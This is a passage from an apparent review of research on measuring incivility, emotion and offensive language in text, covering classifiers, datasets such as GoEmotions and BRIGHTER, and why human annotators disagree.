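Gervais, Chin and Dye (2025) ran a similar test on tweets by members of Congress, the kind of text in which political scientists most often look for incivility. As mentioned earlier, Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Flagging every tweet in a collection would give the same F1 if a fifth of them were uncivil.

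Whether incivility appears to be rising can depend on the classifier used. Törnberg and Chueri (2026), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. The share of severely uncivil tweets rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–22. When they repeated the analysis with average Perspective scores, the rise disappeared. They attribute this to Perspective's unannounced retraining and its weakness in languages other than English. Another possible reason is that the average over all tweets can stay flat while severely uncivil tweets become more common. By both measures, populist parties were less civil than other parties, and governing parties were more civil than the opposition.

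### The harm that rudeness does

One objection to separating incivility from intolerance is that rudeness drives people out of discussions, which is the premise of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. If insults silence some people, they deny them an equal place in the debate, and a measure of tone would also measure harm. *Patterns of Incivility on U.S. Congress Members' Social Media Accounts* cites research suggesting that abuse may lead politicians to retreat from online discussion. Bøggild and Jensen (2024), in *When politicians behave badly*, found that uncivil behaviour between politicians does democratic and social harm, and that citizens can tell it apart from conflict over issues. The damage seems to come from the manner, since people can disagree fiercely without being uncivil.

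Defenders of the distinction can accept that rudeness can do harm and that a platform may have good reason to discourage it. But a measure of tone would still miss the sentence about faith. The writer of "Read the bill, you idiot" can also delete two words and keep the point, whereas the problem with the sentence about faith is its point, so no rewording would fix it.

A rule about tone can also favour the powerful. Harcourt argues in *The Politics of Incivility* that the ability to identify and punish incivility has long been tied to political privilege. If an official calmly proposes to expel a group of immigrants and one of them responds by swearing at the official, only the immigrant has broken a rule against incivility.

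People don't fully agree about tone either. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia showed 1,884 Americans fictional candidates who insulted or ridiculed an opponent, and varied the circumstances. People judged the attacks to be more uncivil when they came from an aggressive candidate or when everyone in the campaign was behaving that way, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers conclude that incivility exists only as a perception. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that context shifts the judgement, and the Stanford politeness ratings show that annotators agree somewhat at the extremes. But a classifier given only the words can't adjust for the speaker or the campaign.

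In *The electoral implications of uncivil and intolerant rhetoric in American politics*, Gervais (2021) found that both kinds of rhetoric reduced support for candidates, but that the effect of intolerance depended on how much racial resentment a voter felt. The data from Bianchi's team and Herrmann's team show that tone is an imperfect guide to intolerance, but neither team measured harm. The claim that intolerance is a more serious harm than incivility is a judgement about equality and democracy, which labelled text can't settle.

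### Grading politicians from 0 to 3

Törnberg and Chueri define incivility as hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language, and they published the prompt that turned this definition into grades. It describes four levels:

| Grade | Description | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Civil, including criticism of policies | "The policy failed" |
| 1 | Sarcasm, mockery, or swearing without a target | "this is crap" |
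| 2 | A direct attack on a person, party, institution or group | "liar", "racist", "idiots" |
| 3 | Dehumanisation, threats, hate speech or the exclusion of a group | "vermin", "they have no place in our society" |

Ten further rules deal with difficult cases. Under one of them, profanity always raises the grade, so "That was bloody brilliant" would get a 1 if the model classifies "bloody" as profanity. Whether the tweet then counts as uncivil depends on the cutoff. About 22.4% of the tweets have a grade of 1 or more, and 5.1% have 2 or more. The main analysis uses a cutoff of 2, which excludes harmless swearing and most sarcasm.

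Attacks on people get a much higher grade than attacks on policies. "The policy failed" gets a 0, while "The minister is incompetent" gets a 2. The prompt also tells the model to ignore whether a claim is true, so calling a politician "corrupt" gets a 2 even after a conviction. A politician who calls a colleague racist for insulting immigrants would get a 2, and the insult would get at least a 2. That is reasonable in a measure of tone, but readers can't tell from a rising count whether such insults or the accusations of racism are becoming more common.

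The model is supposed to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Tweets it can't interpret get a 0, and tweets that quote abuse to condemn it usually do too. Four people checked 1,195 tweets. At the higher cutoff, the model's precision was 84% and its recall 65%, so it missed more severely uncivil tweets than it wrongly flagged. The grading rules probably contribute to this. If those rates held for all the tweets, about 6.6% would be severely uncivil, instead of the 5.1% the model identified. They may not hold, because the researchers deliberately included many close calls in the sample.

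Törnberg and Chueri write that their concept of incivility does not cover hate speech as such, yet under their prompt hate speech and calls for exclusion get a 3, the highest grade. The sentence about faith could therefore get a 3 despite its courteous opening. The scale doesn't measure tone alone, but this has little effect on the overall trend because only about one in ten severely uncivil tweets has a grade of 3. Herrmann and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about incivility and intolerance separately in the same prompt. With no training on their labels, GPT-5.1 matched those labels on 74% of memes for incivility and 81% for intolerance.

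## Emotion categories and whose emotion is labelled

An emotion classifier should label "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" as anger, but most of the classifiers discussed so far should not flag it. Unlike labels such as "offensive", emotion labels describe a state of mind, which only the person who has it can observe. Anyone who builds an emotion classifier has to choose a list of emotions and decide whose emotion the label describes. Dataset builders usually explain the first choice carefully, but the second much less so.

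### Where the lists come from

The six emotions most commonly used as categories are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from studies of facial expressions that people in all cultures share these basic emotions. If he is right, a classifier can sort texts into the same six categories in every language. But his evidence came from faces, so it doesn't show that readers can recognise all six in writing.

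Robert Plutchik's list from 1980 adds anticipation and trust. He treated other emotions as blends of these eight, and described love, for instance, as a blend of joy and trust. A classifier built on this theory must be able to give one text several labels.

Dimensional models replace the categories with numbers. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) uses three: valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, and differ mainly in dominance. A classifier of this kind predicts a position on each scale, so it can distinguish irritation from fury without having a category for either. The three numbers leave out some information, though. When Buechel and Hahn used them to predict ratings of Ekman's emotions in news headlines, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.78 for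 joy and 0.50 for anger, at least as high as the agreement between human raters. For surprise, the correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.36 between humans.

Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the brain constructs each instance of anger from bodily sensations, the situation and a learned concept. They therefore reject the idea that emotions are universal or hard-wired, and hold that anger has no fixed signature in the face or the body. If they are right, there is no reason to expect one in text either. A classifier could still learn which texts a particular group of people call angry, but its labels might not hold for people with a different concept of anger.

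Appraisal theorists focus on how people evaluate events. Someone whose mother was badly treated might feel anger if they blame the nurses and guilt if they blame themselves. This implies that a classifier needs information about what happened and what it meant to the writer, but a short post often contains neither.

### Four emotions in one sentence

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, distinguish four things that an emotion label can describe. They can all differ for the sentence about the nurses:

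| Whose emotion | Possible answer | Whom to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one the writer felt | Anger, or mostly guilt at not having been there | The writer |
| The one the text expresses | Anger, which the writer names | The writer, about what they meant to convey |
| The one a reader attributes to the writer | Anger, perhaps with worry about the mother | Readers, about the writer |
| The one a reader feels | Sympathy from a friend, hurt from one of the nurses | Readers, about themselves |

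Buechel and Hahn give the example of a headline reporting that Italy beat France in a World Cup final. The journalist may feel nothing in particular, while Italian and French readers feel very different things.

Most dataset builders want to know which emotion a text expresses, but they ask outside readers to label it because such readers are cheap and easy to recruit. The labels therefore record perceived emotion, the emotion a reader attributes to the writer. EmoBank's separate "writer" and "reader" ratings can also mislead, because crowdworkers supplied both for its 10,062 sentences. For the "writer" ratings, they judged the writer's emotion from the text. For the "reader" ratings, they estimated what an average reader would feel rather than reporting their own feelings.

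### How Google built GoEmotions

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most widely used emotion datasets, which contains 58,009 English Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral". The team began with emotions that earlier studies had identified in people's reactions to short videos, and revised the list in two trial rounds. They added emotions that raters often suggested, such as disappointment and relief, and dropped five, including boredom and calmness, because raters seldom chose them or disagreed about them.

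The team removed Reddit comments containing words from a list of offensive and adult terms, but kept milder vulgar language because they considered it central to negative emotions. They also read the comments that mentioned identity groups and deleted those they judged offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. They then used an early model to guess each comment's emotion and removed some of the comments with common emotions. The remaining comments are therefore not a random sample of Reddit, and the share of each emotion in the dataset is a poor measure of how often people on Reddit are angry or grateful.

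The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without its author, thread or forum name. They were asked to choose the emotions that the writer expressed, or "neutral" if they weren't certain of any. "Neutral" therefore covers both comments without emotion and comments whose emotion the raters couldn't identify, as "not abusive" did in the relabelling of OLID.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young men, and it is unclear how well raters from India understood their slang and sarcasm. Demszky and colleagues cite research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in broadly the same way, but that research was about tone of voice. They also list the raters' shared background as a possible source of bias in the dataset.

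### What "94% agreement" means

Demszky and colleagues report that at least two raters agreed on at least one label for 94% of the comments. This is a weak test of consensus. Three raters labelled each comment at first, so two could agree while the third chose something else. When no two of them agreed, the team added two more raters, which made a match more likely. A shared "neutral" also counted, even if both raters had chosen it because they were unsure.

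This procedure would produce some agreement even if raters ignored the comments. Suppose each rater picked one label at random, choosing "neutral" 26% of the time (its share of all labels in the dataset) and otherwise choosing equally among the 27 emotions. At least two of the first three raters would agree on 23% of the comments, and having two more raters label the rest would raise the total to 54%. Chance agreement could be even higher in practice, because the emotions are not equally common and raters could choose several at once.

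The observed 94% is well above that, so the raters did share some understanding of the labels. The team acknowledges that it also raised this figure by removing, early on, the emotions that caused disagreement. But three or more raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments.

Agreement differed greatly between emotions, and so did the performance of a BERT model that the team trained on the labels:

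| Emotion | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Classifier's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Disappointment | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The highest-scoring emotions have obvious verbal markers, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. Grief has few markers and is rare, with about one example for every 30 of admiration. For anger, the classifier's precision was 36% and its recall 66%, so nearly two-thirds of its anger labels did not match the raters'.

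In some of these errors, the model confused similar emotions. Average F1 was 0.46 across all the labels, but 0.64 when the team merged them into Ekman's six emotions plus "neutral", with annoyance and disapproval counted as anger. A year later, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, raised the average only to 0.48 with a different model based on BERT.

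### BRIGHTER: more languages, and degrees of emotion

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, many of which had few emotion datasets or none. Its labels describe perceived emotion, which the paper defines as what most people think the speaker might have felt. The paper adds that nobody can know a speaker's true emotion from a short text.

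Annotators rated Ekman's six emotions from 0 (none) to 3 (high). An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it 1 or more and the average rating is above 0.5. If five annotators rate a text's anger 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4 and the text isn't labelled angry. If one of the 1s were a 2, the average would be 0.6 and the text would be labelled angry. Whether a label applies can therefore depend on intensity, and a text can be labelled with an emotion that only two of five annotators saw. Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual ratings, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

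The annotation guide isn't always consistent about whose emotion should be labelled. One of its examples of high anger describes a man who knocks on a door and is killed by a shotgun blast from inside. Any anger in that story is presumably the shooter's, not the narrator's.

Performance varied widely between languages. With eight examples in the prompt, the best of five open language models reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 in Hindi and 0.66 in English, but only 0.27 in Yoruba and 0.20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. A smaller model trained on the dataset reached 0.71 in English, higher than any of the five.

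The gap partly reflects differences in the data. The Hindi texts are mostly sentences that annotators wrote to be emotional, whereas the Yoruba texts come from news reports, whose writers usually keep their feelings out of them. The emotion labels also differ slightly, since the English data has no disgust label and the Afrikaans data has no surprise label. The scores show that the models were unreliable in several African languages, but not how much of that is due to the language rather than the kind of text.

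### Can readers tell what authors meant?

Neither GoEmotions nor BRIGHTER includes labels from the people who wrote the texts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year and labelled them with GoEmotions' 28 categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

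The researchers treated the authors' labels as correct and calculated averages over all the categories:

| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Readers and models both did poorly at identifying the emotions that writers had labelled in their own posts. Merging the categories helped, but the scores stayed low, so mixing up similar emotions such as joy and excitement explains only some of the readers' errors. Both readers and models did best on posts with explicit wording, such as "thank you", and badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism.

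Annotators who shared an author's background did slightly better. When scored individually, they had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for annotators with different backgrounds, a statistically significant difference. The gap was much larger for majority votes, with a median F1 of 0.29 for similar annotators and zero for different ones. This is partly because, when three people choose among 28 categories, often no emotion gets two votes, and a post without a majority label scores zero. Giving the language models the author's age, gender and race hardly improved their results.

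The models' lead over people came entirely from higher recall. They tended to assign more emotions to each post, so they found more of the ones its author had chosen, with the same precision as the similar annotators. Assigning more emotions suits authors who often chose several themselves, but the higher recall doesn't show that the models understood any particular post better.

The study asked authors which emotions they believed their post expressed, although it calls their answers "private states", which suggests feelings. It therefore compares expressed emotion with attributed emotion, and doesn't show how either relates to what the authors felt. The authors' answers also contain some noise. Two of the researchers checked the authors' labels for ones that nothing in the post could justify, and the team flagged 9.2%. They kept these labels because an author might have felt something that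 the post doesn't reveal.

An earlier comparison by Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues came closer to felt emotion by using Vent, a social network whose users tag each message with their own emotional state. Readers who tried to recover the tags for 2,640 messages reached an F1 of 0.15 with 88 emotions and 0.38 with nine broad categories. A model trained on other users' tags scored slightly higher, at 0.18 and 0.40. It scored higher still when predicting the readers' answers (0.25 and 0.47), although it was not trained on any of them. The likely reason is that the model and the readers both had only the text to work from.

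### Separating what people felt from what they posted

Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people from the UK and Ireland, with each post about an event that had caused a particular emotion. Participants described the event and labelled both the emotion they had felt and the one they had expressed in the post. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in 10% of all posts, 13% of those that expressed anger and 2% of those that expressed joy. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones.

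Since the researchers had asked for posts about an event that caused a named emotion, the true rate of mismatch on social media could well be higher. Still, most of the difficulty arose between the post and its reader. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts, and their answers matched the author's expressed emotion with an F1 of 0.47. They matched each other's answers with an F1 of 0.57:

| Emotion | Reader and author | Reader and reader |
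| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Sadness | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Anger | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Surprise | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Readers can therefore agree that a post is joyful when its author meant something else. A majority vote raised F1 only from 0.47 to 0.48, because voting corrects individual mistakes but not misunderstandings that readers share.

Readers who mislabelled an emotion had often misunderstood what happened. The researchers compared the readers' descriptions of each event with the writer's own. The readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions were least alike and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most alike. Models had the same problem. One trained on the posts reached 0.51, while one trained on the writers' descriptions of the events reached 0.60. This fits appraisal theory, and it means that a stronger model can't fully solve the problem, because some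 of the information it needs isn't in the post.

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people chatted with what they believed was an automated customer service assistant but was really a person. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same messages independently. Agreement between a participant and an annotator averaged an alpha of only 0.21. Of the messages that either labelled as gratitude, both did so for only 28%, and for anger the figure was 23%. Annotators saw gratitude in many messages where participants hadn't reported any, perhaps because customers write "thank you" out of habit. Annotators mostly missed the fear and relief that participants reported.

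*CAREBench* (2026) compares emotion labels for 500 personal stories from the people who lived them and from five outsiders per story. Outsiders chose fewer emotions and rated negative ones as slightly weaker, though they were relatively more likely to choose loneliness, panic or guilt.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on observers' ratings of podcast speech could predict how speakers in other recordings rated themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models reached about 0.3 for valence in unscripted monologues and close to 0 for arousal. An observer may be able to tell that a speaker is unhappy but not how agitated they are.

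Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for passages that a language model rated as personally important to the speaker. The complaint about the nurses is probably one of these. However, the same model also produced some of the best predictions, and it may have rated passages as important partly because their emotion was easy to read. El-Tawil and colleagues call for expert ratings to check this.

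### Anger is not hostility

A classifier that labels the sentence about the nurses correctly should assign "anger", and perhaps "disapproval", under GoEmotions' definitions, and anger with a high intensity under BRIGHTER's. A dimensional model should predict low valence and high arousal. These outputs describe the writer's state of mind but not whom the writer is angry with. The anger is about the nurses' conduct, and the post's reader may be a friend, another patient's relative or a hospital manager who needs to know.

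The definitions of anger are also much broader than hostility. In GoEmotions, anger is "a strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism", and only antagonism requires an opponent. BRIGHTER's definition includes frustration and irritation, and its example is "Why is the internet so slow today?!" In another BRIGHTER example, someone says a dictionary has confirmed that a word is a racial slur. The remark has an anger rating of 2 out of 3, though it attacks nobody and probably objects to the slur.

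A message can be angry, hostile to its reader, or both. "Read the bill, you idiot" is both. "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" is hostile to its reader but does not express anger. The complaint about the nurses is angry but, for almost any reader, not hostile.

Anger may still be more common in hostile messages than in others, and a classifier could learn this connection. GoEmotions is poorly suited to measuring the connection's strength because it excludes so many hostile comments. Two of the five words most strongly associated with anger in the remaining comments are forms of the same swear word. A model that learned this association could label "That was bloody brilliant" as angry, although the writer is delighted.

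## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators can label the same text differently because one was careless, the text is ambiguous, or they have different standards. The cause matters because a label that reflects a different standard, unlike a careless one, may not be an error.

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements about offensive language by cause. A linguist read 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed and chose the most likely reason for each split:

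| Cause | Tweets | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" |
| Ambiguity | 503 | 20% | "Trump is a walking petri dish" |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" |
| Carelessness | 12 | 0.5% | "In a singular voice, art across the world", labelled offensive |

"Subjectivity" covers annotators' opinions on divisive topics, their attitude to swearing and their sensitivity to threats. About 40% of the tweets had more than one likely cause of disagreement, and the table includes only the main one for each tweet.

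The linguist had to infer these causes from the tweets, without knowing anything about the crowdworkers. A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets and agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.59). The large share for subjectivity is partly due to the choice of tweets, because the linguist could infer personal bias from a divisive topic and all the tweets were about Covid-19, the 2020 US election or Black Lives Matter. The scheme has no class for vague instructions, so any disagreements they caused would be counted under another class.

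### Carelessness

The tweets come from a dataset that Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Five native speakers from the US labelled each of its 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. Every batch of five tweets included one with a known answer, and the team discarded the batch if the worker mislabelled that tweet. They also removed workers who scored below 70% on these checks.

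Even after this screening, all five workers agreed on only about 43% of the tweets. Four agreed on 29%, and they split three to two on the other 28%. These figures exaggerate how often people disagree, because the team deliberately included many tweets that were difficult for a group of classifiers. The team estimates that workers would split three to two on about 12% of the tweets originally collected.

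The narrow majorities were not random. When the team trained a classifier only on tweets with three-to-two splits, the classifier's F1 was 0.64 with the majority labels and 0.51 with random labels.

Still, the count of 12 careless answers in 2,574 tweets is probably too low. If each worker accidentally mislabeled 1% of clear tweets, about 5% of the tweets that should have been unanimous would split four to one. These would make up about 7% of all four-to-one splits in the dataset, but the linguist attributed only 1% of such splits to carelessness. The linguist may have attributed some slips to other causes, since someone looking for a reason to disagree about a tweet can often find one.

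*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) measured carelessness more directly. Its dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. On hidden test comments with clear answers, the annotators were right 95% to 100% of the time. When 96 comments reappeared in a later batch, annotators repeated their own answer 93.4% of the time on average. Yet the three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments in the dataset.

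These figures can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement was momentary inconsistency. Annotators who judged the same comment twice changed their answer 6.6% of the time. If any two of the three annotators differed only that often, the three would split on about 10% of the comments (1.5 × 6.6%, because three answers are more likely than two to include a mismatch). Most of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between the annotators, provided the repeated comments were typical.

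### Ambiguous text and missing context

In Sandri's data, the most common kinds of ambiguity were sarcasm and reported speech. An annotator who doesn't recognise a quotation may blame the writer for someone else's words. Missing information usually meant a link or a pronoun that the annotators couldn't resolve. Leonardelli and colleagues give the example "Shoulda thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!", in which the "clown" could be a friend or a stranger. In the comment "Catch them and throw them all in prison", it is also unclear who "them" refers to.

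Ambiguity is hard to separate from missing context. "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence" is one of Sandri's examples of sarcasm, but a reader who knows whom the writer had in mind may not find it ambiguous. An experiment could separate the two by showing the surrounding conversation to a random half of the annotators. If that half agreed with each other more than the other half did, missing context was part of the problem.

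Missing context can also make annotators agree, because they may all make the same wrong guess, as Bagdon's readers sometimes did. The level of disagreement is therefore only a partial measure of how much context annotators need.

### What a three-to-two vote is worth

Classifiers score much lower on tweets that annotators disagree about. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets with high or full agreement. Its F1 was 0.86 on test tweets where all five annotators agreed, 0.77 where four did and 0.57 where only three did. They also relabelled 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a 2020 competition in detecting offensive language. The leading systems averaged 0.92, 0.82 and 0.66 at the same three levels of agreement. Only about 10% of these tweets had a three-to-two split, which helps explain why most systems scored above 0.90 overall.

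A classifier can score low on disputed tweets even if it correctly predicts what most people think of them. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a tweet offensive. A random group of five would then reach an "offensive" majority only 68% of the time, so a classifier that always predicted what most people think would be marked wrong on almost a third of such tweets.

Classifiers don't automatically reflect this uncertainty. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) examined how a model trained on the same dataset represented the tweets internally. Even the disputed tweets fell into groups where nearly every tweet got the same prediction, although the predictions for disputed tweets matched the majority labels less often.

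### How much do demographics explain?

Age, race or gender might explain any lasting differences between annotators. For the POPQUORN dataset, described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens recruited people who matched the US population in age, sex and race. On a scale from 1 to 5, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 rated how polite 3,718 work emails were. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

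The researchers estimated how much each characteristic shifted the ratings when people judged the same text:

| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

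Black participants rated comments as more offensive than White participants did, by 0.29 points on average. They also rated emails as more polite. People aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings than the youngest group on both scales. These groups may perceive both offence and courtesy more strongly, or they may just give high ratings more readily.

Pei and Jurgens don't report what share of the variance in ratings is explained by demographics, but the table allows a rough estimate. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.29 points would account for (0.29 / 2)², or about 2%, of the variance in a sample that was half Black and half White. The largest gap between two age groups, 0.49 points, would account for about 6% in a sample split evenly between those two groups. Most of the variance must come from the texts and from differences between people in the same group, though a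 small average gap can still change the label of a borderline comment.

Pei and Jurgens also found that the original scores for the Reddit comments correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White participants, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian participants. This seems to suggest a bigger effect, and they conclude that the original scores may largely reflect White annotators' views. However, a representative sample contains far more White people, so the averages for White participants combine more ratings and are less noisy. If about six White participants and one Black participant rated a typical comment, the difference in noise alone could explain the gap. With an alpha of 0.29, a single White participant's ratings should correlate with the original scores at only about 0.42.

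Other research also points to individual differences. Orlikowski and colleagues, whom Pei and Jurgens cite, argue in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) that demographics alone can't explain the variation between annotators. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that individuals behave like the average member of their group. In the Arabic study, the three Moroccan annotators were all born and living in Morocco and aged 20 to 31, but the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that they had different thresholds for sexism. The hidden test comments can't confirm this, because they were clear cases.

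### Culture

Norms can differ between countries, even those with a common language. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite research in which annotators who spoke the same language but came from different countries labelled the same content differently. Their own dataset can't be used to measure this effect, because the Moroccan and Egyptian annotators judged only comments in their own dialect. A majority of annotators labelled 49% of the Moroccan comments and 35% of the Egyptian ones as sexist. The difference may come from stricter Moroccan annotators or from more sexism in the Moroccan comments.

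Their recruitment also limited the cultural variety within each group. In a first trial, they accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest. They then also required annotators to have been born in the country and to hold its nationality. This suits a study of each community's own standards, but it means the annotators disagree less than a platform's actual users would.

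To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need people from several countries to judge the same texts under the same instructions. If those people speak different languages, researchers would also have to translate the texts, which may make an insult milder or harsher.

### Agreeing with the message

Annotators' beliefs can affect their labels within a single culture. Pei and Jurgens cite a study by Sap and colleagues that examined how annotators' identities and prior beliefs affect their ratings of toxic language and found significant differences by gender and race. Pei and Jurgens themselves found hardly any difference between men and women.

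A Turkish project had to discard an entire round of labels, apparently because of annotators' beliefs. For *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, Altinok (2025) collected 52,000 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a discussion site, on subjects such as politics, women and refugees. Professional annotators labelled each entry as hateful, offensive, neutral or "civilized". In the first round, they marked many entries about politics and women as neutral even though the entries contained profanity or mocked the people described. Altinok concluded that annotators who agreed with an entry often overlooked its offensive tone.

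This explanation is plausible but untested, since Altinok inferred the annotators' opinions from their labels. A test would record their opinions beforehand and compare how supporters and opponents of a view labelled the same insult. Sandri and colleagues similarly suspect that annotators who called attacks on Donald Trump inoffensive were likely to be Joe Biden supporters, and vice versa.

The project then wrote more detailed guidelines, with many examples of borderline cases. In the second round, agreement rose from 61.2 to 91.2 on a measure where 100 is perfect. Clearer instructions probably helped a lot, but the annotators may also have learned from the first round what the project expected of them.

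### Unclear categories and the design of the task

The Turkish result suggests that some disagreements that look personal depend on the instructions. Swearing is probably another example. Sandri's linguist attributed about a quarter of the disagreements in the test portion of Leonardelli's dataset mainly to swearing, and classified it as a form of subjectivity. But under OLID's definition any profanity makes a tweet offensive, so personal attitudes to swearing shouldn't matter. Leonardelli's instructions had no such rule, and the team had to add one before relabelling the OffensEval tweets. Including it from the start might have prevented many of these disagreements.

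The randomised experiment with screen layouts by Kern and colleagues is still the best evidence that task design affects labels. But most designs affect all annotators alike, so a design can shift the labels without causing disagreement within a single dataset. The effect then appears only when someone compares two versions of the task.

Different standards can lead to disagreement even among automated methods. In *From Ground Trust to Truth*, Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025) applied three such methods to 9.28 million Korean comments on political news. One combined classifiers trained on older human-labelled datasets, another combined language models given different prompts, and the third had copies of a language model debate each other. For comments about the presidential office, the classifiers marked 60% as offensive and the other two methods about 80%. All three gave the same label to 65%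 of these comments. The comparison doesn't explain why Korean readers disagree, but it shows how much a label can depend on the method used to assign it.

### Overlaps, boundaries and blanks

Emotion labels complicate annotation further because several emotions can apply to the same text. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines labels for 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants gave each passage up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, values that many researchers would dismiss as unusable. The study found three patterns behind these low figures.

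One cause of disagreement was overlap between categories. The two most active annotators listed the same emotion first for only 42% of the passages, but they shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When one chose fear, the other was more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but neither tended to choose both for the same passage. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as competing descriptions of approaching danger.

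Annotators also drew the boundaries between emotions differently. One never combined anger with joy, while the other did so more often than chance would predict. To check this on a larger scale, the researchers compared 76 GoEmotions raters with others who had labelled the same comments. Most chose a similar number of emotions, but one chose almost two more per comment than the others. After adjusting for these differences in number, the researchers still found that some raters tended to merge particular pairs, such as joy and excitement, while others kept them apart.

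The remaining pattern came from blank answers. The third annotator of the Hemingway passages labelled only 184 of them. Counting the blanks as "no emotion" gave this annotator an F1 of 0.08 with the most active one, compared with 0.39 on the 184 labelled passages alone. Part of this difference may be because the third annotator labelled mostly easier passages, since the other two annotators also agreed better on them (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall).

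All three annotators were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group, so broad demographic differences can't explain much of their disagreement. Öhman and colleagues do not describe the patterns as proven causes. An annotator who has just chosen anger, for instance, may add disgust because it comes to mind more easily.

They also used data from BRIGHTER to separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was. Annotators disagreed most about whether fear was present and least about whether anger was. Among those who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions. An average rating can therefore hide whether two people agreed that a writer was mildly afraid or disagreed about whether the writer was afraid at all.

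### Why one agreement figure can't identify the cause

Statistics such as kappa and alpha measure how often answers match, whatever the reason. An example from Öhman and colleagues shows how much information is lost:

| Situation | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An additional emotion | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| Competing readings | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
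| A missing answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank |

If the blank counts as "no emotion", then in every row two of the three annotators chose fear and one chose anticipation. An alpha calculated separately for each emotion depends only on these counts, so it would be the same for all three rows, even though only the middle row contains a direct conflict between fear and anticipation.

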